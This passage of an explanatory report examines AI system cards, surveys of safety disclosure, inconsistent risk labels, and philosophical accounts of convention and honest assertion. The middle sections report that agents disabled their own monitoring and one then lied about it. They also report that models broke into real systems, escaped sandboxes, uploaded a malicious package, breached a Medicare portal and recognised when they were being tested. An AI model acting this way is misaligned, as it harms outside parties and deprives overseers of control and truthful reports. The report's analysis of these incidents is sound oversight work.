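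Simula also criticizes a background measure that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Such a measure affects capability claims as well as safety claims, because some customers may get worse answers than they would expect from the published scores.

### From test results to a judgment of risk

A card can describe a test in detail and still not make clear why the result means the risk is acceptable. An independent analyst could not tell from the results of OpenAI's multiple-choice biology tests whether o1-preview, a 2024 model, met the company's definition of "high risk". According to Transformer, the analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

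Anthropic's recent biology tests are much more realistic, but it is still hard to see how the results lead to its conclusions. For Mythos 5.2, teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic noted that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

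Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but described such close calls as "ultimately a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers many numbers and then makes an overall judgment. The evidence allows Anthropic's conclusion, since fast help with a poor plan is less dangerous than fast help with a good one. But without the clearer threshold Mowshowitz asked for, readers can't tell whether a score of 5 out of 10 would have changed the decision.

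He disagreed with another judgment, that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. OpenAI, by contrast, declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. The two decisions don't show which model is better at AI research, since each company defines its own thresholds.

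Models that recognize tests make these judgments harder. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict, so it says it also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the models' inner workings. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. OpenAI also reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

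Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 about two months earlier. The result is more impressive because most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model that stayed inside usually had to accept failure. But the rate alone doesn't show whether the drop came from better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

Anthropic's overall risk label does not reflect these changes. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, although the sandbox rate had fallen by a factor of nearly seven. Both ratings may be right, since the incidents revealed problems that earlier tests had missed, but the label is little help in judging whether one model is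 safer than another.

When OpenAI added its caveat about reliability to the GPT-6 Astra card, it also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and how its honeypot test related to that training. A honeypot is a tempting target that the model should leave alone. OpenAI had reported a 0% rate on this test, but a perfect result is weaker evidence that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations if it was trained on situations very similar to the test.

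### Three surveys of disclosure

Individual cards can't show how common good reporting is. Three surveys have tried to measure this, with different samples and different definitions of disclosure.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they have disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points, compared with averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The index measures openness, so a company can earn a point for disclosing something unflattering.

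Individual companies changed less than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests. The researchers revised the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Among the nine companies scored in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gained. Some of the losses occurred because companies disclosed less. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

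Cooperation also affected the scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered the material itself, with help from an AI agent. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, partly because a submission can contain facts the company has not published elsewhere. A low score may therefore mean that a company withholds information, or only that it did not submit a report. The drop in participation is still a loss of openness, regardless of how the team worded its indicators.

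The AI Agent Index covers products instead of companies. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, for example by browsing the web or writing and running code. Researchers led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge selected 30 widely available agents from developers worth more than $1 billion, and recorded 45 facts about each from public information and correspondence with developers. The university's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and there was no data from outside tests for 23.

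Most of these agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model that has a card, so at least some of the other 26 had some safety documentation. Staufer responds that an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and policies, which a test of the underlying model doesn't cover. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page. Browser agents are the most exposed to such attacks and had the largest gaps, with 64% of the safety-related fields empty, compared with 43% for chat agents. The index covers information available up to the end of 2025, and developers have released many new agents since then.

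SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Indian Express reports. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and developers had published results by launch day for only nine models. SemiAnalysis counted specific results for a named model, such as how often the model produces harmful output or resists jailbreaks, but not general statements that a model had undergone safety training.

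The 3.6% is hard to interpret. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so the count must include many smaller variants and older models as well as flagships. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, whose percentage might also be much lower than their reputation suggests if counted the same way. It also could not see tests that companies had run privately. A narrower and more informative finding from the same report is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and of the risk of losing control of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish results on all of these.

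### What stays undisclosed

In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points in the category covering basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Developers published test results much more readily, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

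None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers can't rule out that a model scored well on a benchmark because it had already seen the questions. The companies have better excuses for some of their other omissions. A detailed account of how a model failed a biological test could help an attacker, and a list of data sources could help a competitor or a plaintiff in a copyright case.

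Readers also learn little about models that a company uses only internally. Developers generally publish a card when they release a model, and OpenAI describes its hub as a place for evaluations of "deployed AI systems". But developers often use their strongest models for months before release, and sometimes announce what those models can do before there is a card describing their risks. For example, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 came from an unreleased model.

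A model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. Inside the company, it may be able to read and change valuable code, including the code that monitors it, and thieves may try to steal it. Developers can reasonably object to publishing 300 pages about every internal version, because internal models change from week to week and a full system card would soon be out of date. An early card would also tell rivals how far the developer has got. These objections are weaker for a short statement about what the model may access, who monitors it and what has gone wrong.

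OpenAI has begun to publish descriptions of its internal precautions. Its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 each have a section on internal deployment. In the later one, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, OpenAI writes that it uses the models internally under controls similar to those for customers. OpenAI has also reported that it paused some training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on August 28, 2026. The public learned about these decisions afterwards and only from OpenAI, but few developers have published dated accounts of their internal precautions.

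In April 2026, Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview, although only selected organizations could use the model.

### Incident reports in 2026

A system card describes what a model did in tests up to its release. Until recently, developers published few incident reports, which describe what went wrong in practice. The University of Cambridge reported that at the end of 2025, known security incidents or concerns were public for only five of the 30 agents in its index.

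By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. On October 20, OpenAI described two newer cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the behavior could be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

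Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers could have downloaded it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also faulted the models, which it said had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behavior misaligned but found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

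CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and in September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Nobody can rank these developers by the number of incidents they have reported. OpenAI's list of 19 cases covers misbehavior by agents more broadly, while Anthropic's list of four covers break-ins during tests. A company with more users or better monitoring will also find more incidents, and one that doesn't look for them can truthfully say that it knows of none.

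In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone don't show when OpenAI noticed the breach, so the delay could mean that its monitoring was weak, that it withheld a known breach from the government, or both.

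## The view that honest claims need shared conventions

On this view, a developer that sincerely wants to inform the public can still fail, because a claim informs readers only if they attach the same meaning to its words as the developer does. That meaning depends on how other people use the words, so no developer can decide it alone. When developers use "solves", "High" or "low risk" in different senses, readers can't work out what each developer believes. Developers and readers therefore need to agree on common meanings.

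The philosophy behind this view comes mainly from David Lewis, who wanted to explain in *Convention* (1969) how words come to have meanings. Applying his account to AI developers requires two further assumptions: that an industry's technical terms work like the words of a language and, more doubtfully, that developers and their readers mostly want the same thing.

### Lewis's account of convention

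Lewis starts from coordination problems. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* describes these as situations in which people's choices depend on one another, their interests mostly coincide, and there are at least two equilibria, which are combinations of choices where nobody would do better by changing only their own. One of Lewis's examples is a phone call that cuts off. If both people redial at once, neither gets through, and if both wait, the conversation is over. In Oberlin, where Lewis grew up, the original caller redialed, but a rule that the other person redials would have worked just as well.

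A convention is a regularity in behavior that solves a problem of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*, a regularity counts as a convention in a population if six conditions nearly always hold:

- Everyone conforms to it.
- Everyone believes that the others conform.
- This belief gives each person a reason to conform as well.
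- People generally prefer that everyone conforms rather than almost everyone.
- At least one other regularity could have played the same role.
- Everyone knows all this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Driving on the right in the United States meets all six. Eating is just as regular, but it isn't a convention because people have no alternative.

Lewis treats a language as a pairing of sentences with meanings. A community speaks a particular language, L, if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. People are truthful in L if they say a sentence only when they believe what it means in L, and trusting in L if they believe what other people's sentences mean in L. Because truthfulness is defined relative to a language, a developer can be truthful in one language while its readers are trusting in another.

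### Two labels, two codes

Lewis used simplified situations called signaling games to show how signals can acquire meaning. Lepore and Stone illustrate these games with the story of Paul Revere, in which the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, as long as Revere knew it.

The same game can describe a safety label. Suppose a developer tests a model, learns whether its risk is above or below a threshold, and then publishes one of two labels, "Level 1" or "Level 2". A hospital that can't see the test results decides whether to restrict the model or use it freely. Both parties get a payoff of 1 if the hospital restricts a model above the threshold or freely uses one below it, and 0 otherwise.

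Two codes allow perfect communication. "Level 2" means that the risk is above the threshold in the rising code and below it in the falling code. Existing scales run in both directions. A category 1 hurricane is the weakest kind, whereas DEFCON 1 is the US military's highest state of alert.

| | Hospital reads by the rising code | Hospital reads by the falling code |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer labels by the rising code** | 1 | 0 |
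| **Developer labels by the falling code** | 0 | 1 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, and the payoffs favor neither. Suppose the developer uses the rising code and the hospital uses the falling one. The developer finds that the risk is above the threshold and publishes "Level 2", and the hospital concludes that the model is safe to use freely. The developer said what it believed, so it did not lie. But the hospital will be wrong about every model, when it could be right half the time by tossing a coin.

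The problem is harder to solve when there are many developers. Suppose 20% of all models are above the threshold, half of the developers use each code, and the hospital doesn't know which developer uses which. Then half of the models above the threshold and half of those below it are labeled "Level 2". Of the models with that label, 20% are above the threshold, the same share as among all models, so the hospital learns nothing from the label. If three quarters of the developers use the rising code, the share rises to about 43%, and it reaches 100% only if all of them do. This is the best argument for shared conventions, because every developer in the example is truthful in its own code, yet no single developer can make the label reliable across the industry.

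A developer can publish a key to its code, which helps readers who see it. But people often repeat labels without the key, just as they repeat benchmark scores without the test conditions. Once a developer learns that its readers use the opposite code, it knows what they will conclude from the label alone and can no longer treat the misunderstanding as an accident. If it keeps publishing the label without the key, its statement can be deceptive in Sobel's sense even though it is not a lie.

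### Risk labels for biological weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a threshold for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares the thresholds as the companies worded them in the first half of 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Label | Who receives the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
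| Anthropic: threshold requiring ASL-3 safeguards | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it |
| Google: first critical capability level for CBRN | Someone with few resources | Become substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event |

The definitions overlap, but they can classify the same model differently. A model might help a chemistry student make a small quantity of a known poison but give no useful help with spreading it. Read literally, OpenAI's definition would put this model at "High". The model might not meet Anthropic's threshold, which also includes deployment, and it would probably fall short of Google's, which requires mass casualties. The three developers could therefore truthfully give different answers about whether the model had crossed their threshold. This comparison uses the 2025 wordings, which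 each company can revise, so the differences may have changed.

The labels also name different kinds of things. "High" describes what a model can do. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is a set of safeguards that Anthropic applies when a model reaches a certain ability or when Anthropic cannot rule out that it has. Lepore and Stone point out that Lewis's signaling games do not separate describing a situation from saying what to do about it. A single lantern can mean that the British are coming by land or that the listener should defend against a land attack. The difference doesn't matter for Revere, but it matters to someone comparing two AI models, because a developer may apply strong safeguards to a model whose abilities it has not fully measured.

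Even OpenAI's definition of "High" capability is open to interpretation. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model to give "meaningful" help compared with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model could therefore reach "High" while adding little to what people can already get from other recent models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, objects that the definition leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

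The next level up, "Critical", applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the full production of a biological threat without human help once it has access to laboratory equipment. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "High" for biology and chemistry in November 2026, and its system card has separate sections for the tests behind each level. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved "Critical" in biology but was not confident in that judgment. Because OpenAI had published its definitions, he had something specific to agree or disagree with, which he would not have had if the company had used the word "High" without defining it.

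#### One company, two meanings

OpenAI has a second set of definitions in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Its "Tier 2" for biological and chemical weapons uses almost exactly the same words as "High", but the two documents define severe harm very differently.

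| Document | What counts as severe harm |
|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident |

An attack that killed 200 people and did $5 billion in damage would count as severe under the second definition but not under the first. The sentence "our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" is therefore a stronger claim under the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently and explains that one of them follows legal requirements. Someone who reads both documents can find the difference, but if a journalist quotes the sentence alone, readers can't tell which definition applies.

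The same label can also rest on different amounts of evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. The OpenAI governance document explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. "Critical" might therefore describe a model that OpenAI thinks has a 15% chance of having the ability, or one it thinks has a 95% chance. Applying the label without direct evidence is sensible for choosing safeguards, since waiting for certainty could be dangerous. But a hospital deciding how urgently to repair its software would want to know how likely the model is to have the ability.

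Readers may also misjudge what a developer will do after applying a label. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI listed stricter controls and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. It did not say whether these controls met the Critical standard. A reader who knew only the framework might have expected all development of Astra to stop.

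### What English settles

One objection is that developers and their readers already share a language. The sentence "Our model solved 82 of 100 tasks in at least one of ten attempts" needs no agreement within the AI industry, because English speakers know what "at least one" and "ten attempts" mean. The objection is sound for sentences like this one. A shared language also makes a complete reversal of meaning, as in the hospital example, unlikely for ordinary words, since hardly anyone would use "high risk" to mean a small risk.

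Developers often prefer short terms whose ordinary English meanings are much less precise. "Very low" means less than "low", but there is no agreed boundary between them. When Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", readers who saw only the new rating could not tell how likely Anthropic thought serious harm was, and might have taken the rating as good news.

"Solves" is ambiguous in another way, because it can refer to the best of ten attempts as well as a single one. A student who finds the answer on the third try has solved the problem, but customers expect a mechanic who "solves engine problems" to fix the engine on most visits. "High" is also ambiguous. An ordinary reader could take it to mean that the remaining danger is high, whereas OpenAI uses it to describe an ability and may believe that its safeguards have made the danger small.

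The philosopher Henry Jackman (1999) raises a related problem for Lewis's own theory in *Convention and Language*. Jackman discusses Hilary Putnam's admission that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Most things that Putnam might say about elms, such as that they lose their leaves in winter, would also be true in a language that swapped the two words, so his behavior fits both languages. Yet his word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other people who can tell the trees apart. In another example, from Tyler Burge, a man named Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh until his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. Bert accepts the correction, so he seems to have meant what doctors mean by the word all along, even though he used it wrongly.

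Jackman argues that Lewis's account cannot explain these cases, because it requires speakers to know for themselves when their words apply. If he is right, customers can share a vocabulary for AI without all knowing the definition of each label, because they can rely on experts, as Putnam and Bert do. This works best when the experts agree, as doctors largely do about what arthritis is. But the people who know most about "High" work at OpenAI, and those who know most about ASL-3 work at Anthropic. For "low risk", no group of experts has the authority to correct everyone else.

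The experts may also not know enough. Jackman recalls Putnam's point that people in the 18th century meant the same by "water" as people do today, although nobody then could have distinguished it from a chemically different liquid that looked and tasted the same. "Aligned" may be similar if it refers to a property of models that nobody can yet reliably test for. Defining the word by a score on current tests would give the industry a clear convention, but people could then mistake a good score for the property they care about. Shared conventions are therefore safer for terms that describe what a tester did, such as the number of attempts, than for terms that describe something poorly understood.

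Some philosophers reject Lewis's approach altogether, among them Donald Davidson, whose attack on convention supports the view that one developer can be honest alone.

### Conventions without agreement

The shared meanings in a language cannot all have come from explicit agreement, because people would have needed a language to reach the first one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about this, in which a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" meets and agrees to call a cow a cow. AI developers already have a language, so if they do need shared meanings, they could negotiate them, but Lewis's answer to Russell's puzzle suggests that they might not have to.

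Conventions can arise through salience and precedent. An option is salient if it stands out from the others, so people who can't communicate may all pick it. The economist Thomas Schelling found that strangers can coordinate this way much more often than chance would predict. Their success sets a precedent, so they expect one another to make the same choice next time. Each further success strengthens that expectation until the choice becomes a convention. Conventions can also start with an explicit agreement, as the Geneva Conventions did, but Lewis's definition doesn't require one.

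Precedent already has some influence on safety frameworks, as companies borrow ideas and document formats from one another. OpenAI writes in footnotes to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. It also credits METR, which first proposed policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities. The companies still have no common threshold for biological weapons, perhaps because a company can copy a format without changing how it judges its own models.

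Precedents are also easy to disturb. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a new version of its framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the document, much of which dates from 2023. That is a good reason to revise it, but if OpenAI moves a threshold and keeps the name "High", readers who learned the old meaning will misread the label until they notice the change.

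### Experiments with invented codes

In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) tested whether groups can form codes without agreeing on them. They ran 20 sessions, each with 12 students from the University of California, Irvine. Six acted as senders and six as receivers. In every round, a computer paired each sender with a random receiver and showed the sender one of two symbols, such as @ or !. The sender chose one of two signals, such as # or %, and the receiver then guessed which symbol the sender had seen.

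Bruner and colleagues chose symbols with no obvious connection or order and changed their positions on the screen, so that participants could not rely on salience. Participants could not talk to one another, and after each round they learned only what had happened in their own pair. Each treatment lasted 60 rounds. The researchers paid participants $7 for showing up, plus $4 for a success or $1 for a failure in each of two randomly chosen rounds.

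| Treatment | Groups that formed a clear code |
|---|---|
| Two symbols, equally likely | 4 of 4 |
| Two symbols, one appearing 70% of the time | 7 of 8 |
| Two symbols, one appearing 90% of the time | 4 of 8 |
| Three symbols and three signals, equally likely | 3 of 10 |

When the two symbols were equally likely, most participants were following a common code by the 30th round. Few groups communicated perfectly, partly because some participants stubbornly kept to a code that nobody else used. In the successful groups of the 70% treatment, receivers guessed correctly about 90% of the time in the last ten rounds. The groups with three symbols did worse, but their success rates were still rising when the experiment ended, so some might have formed a code with more time.

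These results are good evidence that people can create a simple convention without negotiating. They also suggest that this is likely to fail when one symbol is much more common than the other. If one symbol appears 90% of the time, a receiver who always guesses it will be right in 90% of rounds and gains little from learning a code. The sender also sees the rare symbol only about six times in 60 rounds. A state that occurs 1% of the time would appear an average of 0.6 times in 60 rounds, so many senders would never see it.

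*How signaling conventions are established* (Cochran and Barrett, 2021) describes a later experiment with a similar design that varied the number of signals. It had 16 sessions of 12 participants. With two symbols and two signals, seven of eight groups approached an optimal code, compared with six of eight with three signals and five of eight with six. When there were three symbols but only two signals, the best possible success rate was two thirds, because two signals can't distinguish three symbols. Three of 12 groups came close to that rate. Extending the game from 60 to 90 rounds did not help.

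The groups with spare signals almost always developed synonyms. Most senders settled on one signal for each symbol, but different senders chose different signals, and receivers had to learn them all. Cochran and Barrett observed that receivers sometimes interpreted a rare signal correctly and then forgot its meaning a few rounds later. AI developers similarly use "High", ASL-3 and critical capability levels for roughly the same danger. The experiment suggests that people can cope with several vocabularies if each word has a stable meaning, although it takes more time and effort. Companies therefore don't all need to use the same label to have shared conventions. A reliable translation between their labels would serve much of the same purpose, but the poison example shows that the current labels don't translate exactly.

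A more serious difficulty is that developers have few signals for many states. A framework with two named levels must sort models that differ in many ways into "High", "Critical" or neither, so even a perfectly understood label leaves out much of what the developer knows. More levels would carry more information but be harder to learn without help. In computer simulations of simple trial-and-error learning, which Cochran and Barrett review, about 9% of runs fail to reach an optimal code with three states and three signals, about 21% with four of each, and about 59% with eight. People in the experiments learned much faster than the simulated learners and in a somewhat different way, so the figures are evidence only that the task gets harder as states and signals are added.

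Participants mostly kept a signal that had worked and changed it after several failures in a row. That method requires them to find out whether they have succeeded. Customers can often find out whether a capability claim is accurate. A programmer who buys a model because it "solves most software tasks" will learn within days roughly what the phrase means in practice, and developers that use it loosely will hear complaints. But readers may never learn whether a claim about a rare catastrophe was accurate. If a model rated "low risk" causes no disaster, the reason may be that the risk was low, that its safeguards worked, or that the developer was lucky. Trial and error is therefore more likely to produce common meanings for everyday capability terms than for safety labels, where an explicit agreement would help more.

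The experiments also paid senders and receivers for the same outcomes. A developer shares some interests with its customers, since a disaster would hurt both, but it also earns money when they use its models. Suppose the developer in the hospital example benefits whenever the hospital uses the model freely, whatever the risk. Under either code, it will then always publish the label that the hospital reads as "below the threshold", and the hospital will learn nothing from it. An agreement on what the labels mean would turn some of these statements into clear lies, but the developer would still benefit from making them unless someone could detect the lies and penalize it.

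## The view that one developer can be honest alone

On this view, a developer can speak honestly without waiting for its rivals. It can describe in ordinary English what it tested, how it ran the tests and what it does not know, and it can define any word that readers might take differently. People understand a speaker mainly by working out what the speaker intends, and a developer can make its intentions clear without an industry-wide code. Whether it has good enough grounds for a claim depends on its own evidence, and an agreement with rivals would not improve that evidence.

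### Grice on meaning

The view starts from Paul Grice's account of meaning. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two senses of "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake, because that is what people intend by ringing it. According to Grice, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention.

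Hidden intentions therefore don't count. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but does not mean anything by it, since the plan fails if the detective sees through it. Grice also compares two ways of letting a husband know that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, but a drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it meant to tell him something.

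System cards contain two sorts of evidence. Readers can draw their own conclusions from a complete transcript of a model breaking out of its sandbox, whatever the developer hoped they would think. The words "low risk" inform only readers who believe that the developer is trying to inform them. A developer acting alone can replace some of its assurances with evidence that readers can judge for themselves, but it still chooses which transcripts to publish.

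A developer that expects nobody to believe it may not intend to produce a belief, and on Grice's definition it then does not seem to mean anything. Green discusses a similar case in *Assertion and Convention*. Joan of Arc might tell her accusers that God tells her what to do, knowing that they are too prejudiced to believe her, yet she plainly means it. Green therefore drops the requirement that the speaker intend to affect an audience. The speaker only has to express a belief or take on a commitment openly, so that anyone who pays attention can see that this is intentional. On Green's version, a developer can make a sincere safety claim even if it expects every reader to doubt it.

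### Davidson on convention

Donald Davidson made two arguments against the idea that communication depends on convention. The first concerns sincerity. The philosopher Michael Dummett had proposed that people make an assertion by deliberately uttering a sentence that others recognize as falling under a general convention. Davidson replied that actors and jokers can exploit any such convention. In Green's illustration, someone stranded in the wilderness spills lighter fluid over the last of the food, and a companion says, "That was brilliant." The companion deliberately utters a sentence with the right form for an assertion, but does not assert that the spill was brilliant.

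If AI developers agreed on a seal that meant "we sincerely believe this claim", a dishonest developer would print it too. Sincerity therefore has to come from each developer. The seal could still be useful, because a developer that had printed it could not later say it had only been speculating.

Davidson's second argument is that people regularly understand words used in ways they have never met. The title of his paper, *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, comes from Mrs. Malaprop, a character in an 18th-century play who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners have no convention that gives "derangement" this meaning, yet they understand her. Davidson describes this with two "theories", or ways of interpreting a speaker. A listener's prior theory is how they are prepared to interpret the speaker before the conversation, and their passing theory is how they actually interpret a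 particular utterance. The speaker's passing theory is the interpretation he intends the listener to use. Communication succeeds when the two passing theories match, even if the prior theories were different.

Speakers still cannot mean whatever they like by a word. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" to Alice and claims that "glory" means a nice knockdown argument. Davidson says Humpty Dumpty cannot mean this, because he knows Alice has no way of working it out. When a critic compared the philosopher Keith Donnellan to Humpty Dumpty, Donnellan used the same sentence in his reply. His readers understood it in Humpty Dumpty's sense because the discussion had given them the background. By this standard, OpenAI can use "High" in its own sense if it has good reason to think readers have the clues to understand it.

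In *The Reality of Language*, Lepore and Ludwig distinguish two readings of Davidson's claim that people don't need to know conventional meanings. The weak reading is that people could do without this knowledge in principle, and the strong reading is that people with ordinary human limits don't need it in practice. Lepore and Ludwig point out that Mrs. Malaprop's listeners do use this knowledge, since they notice that her words, taken in the usual sense, don't fit the situation. A developer writing alone can accept this, because it can rely on the conventions of English and only has to do without special conventions for AI.

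### Readers who cannot ask

Grice and Davidson mostly discuss people who know something about each other and can react to what they hear. A system card has thousands of readers its writers will never meet. Listeners easily notice Mrs. Malaprop's mistake because "a nice derangement of epitaphs" would be absurd, and the similar sound of "epithets" leads them to the right word. When a developer publishes "82%" and means the best of ten attempts, readers have no such clue, because 82% is also a plausible single-attempt score.

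Davidson acknowledges that people fall back on standard usage with strangers. Someone who orders a cup of coffee or directs a taxi driver may know so little about the listener that they can only expect a standard interpretation. Developers should expect the same from readers of a system card, and should therefore explain any unusual meaning where they use the word, because a journalist may copy a sentence from page 200 without having seen a definition on page 12.

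Readers also can't interrupt to ask for an explanation, as Alice can when she doesn't understand Humpty Dumpty. OpenAI offered a comparable explanation when it added its caveat about reliability to the GPT-6 Astra card, but people who read the card in the first six days may never have seen it.

A reader may also miss a statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Austin held that a speaker has not warned someone who did not hear the warning. Asserting seems to be different, since a speaker can assert that the station is closed even if the other person has already left the room. If that is right, a developer that mentions a serious flaw once in a 319-page document has asserted that the flaw exists but has not warned most of its customers. An honest developer that wants to warn people has to put the warning where they will read it.

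*Coordination, Triangulation, and Language Use* (Armstrong 2015) defends Lewis's account of convention against Davidson. It argues that a single use can start a convention, whereas Davidson assumed that people must learn a convention before they use it. If a stranger walking a dog says that "Mupsy loves to greet strangers with a lick", the listener learns the dog's name from the sentence, and both people can use it from then on. A developer acting alone can likewise start a small convention with each reader by defining "High" in its system card. It has to keep the definition stable, because readers will expect the word to have the same meaning next time.

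Armstrong also shows that existing words limit what speakers can invent. English speakers accept the new verb in "the delivery boy porched the paper at every house", but "airplane to Australia" sounds wrong to many. The usual explanation is that English already has the verb "fly". AI developers should likewise be slow to invent terms for things that have a plain name. "Ten attempts" needs no definition, and a reader who sees a new term in its place may suspect that the term refers to something else.

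### What a speaker owes

A developer can state a claim clearly without being entitled to make it. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a speaker to assert something. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, lists four candidate requirements: the speaker must know the claim, the claim must be true, the speaker must have justification to believe it, or the speaker must believe it.

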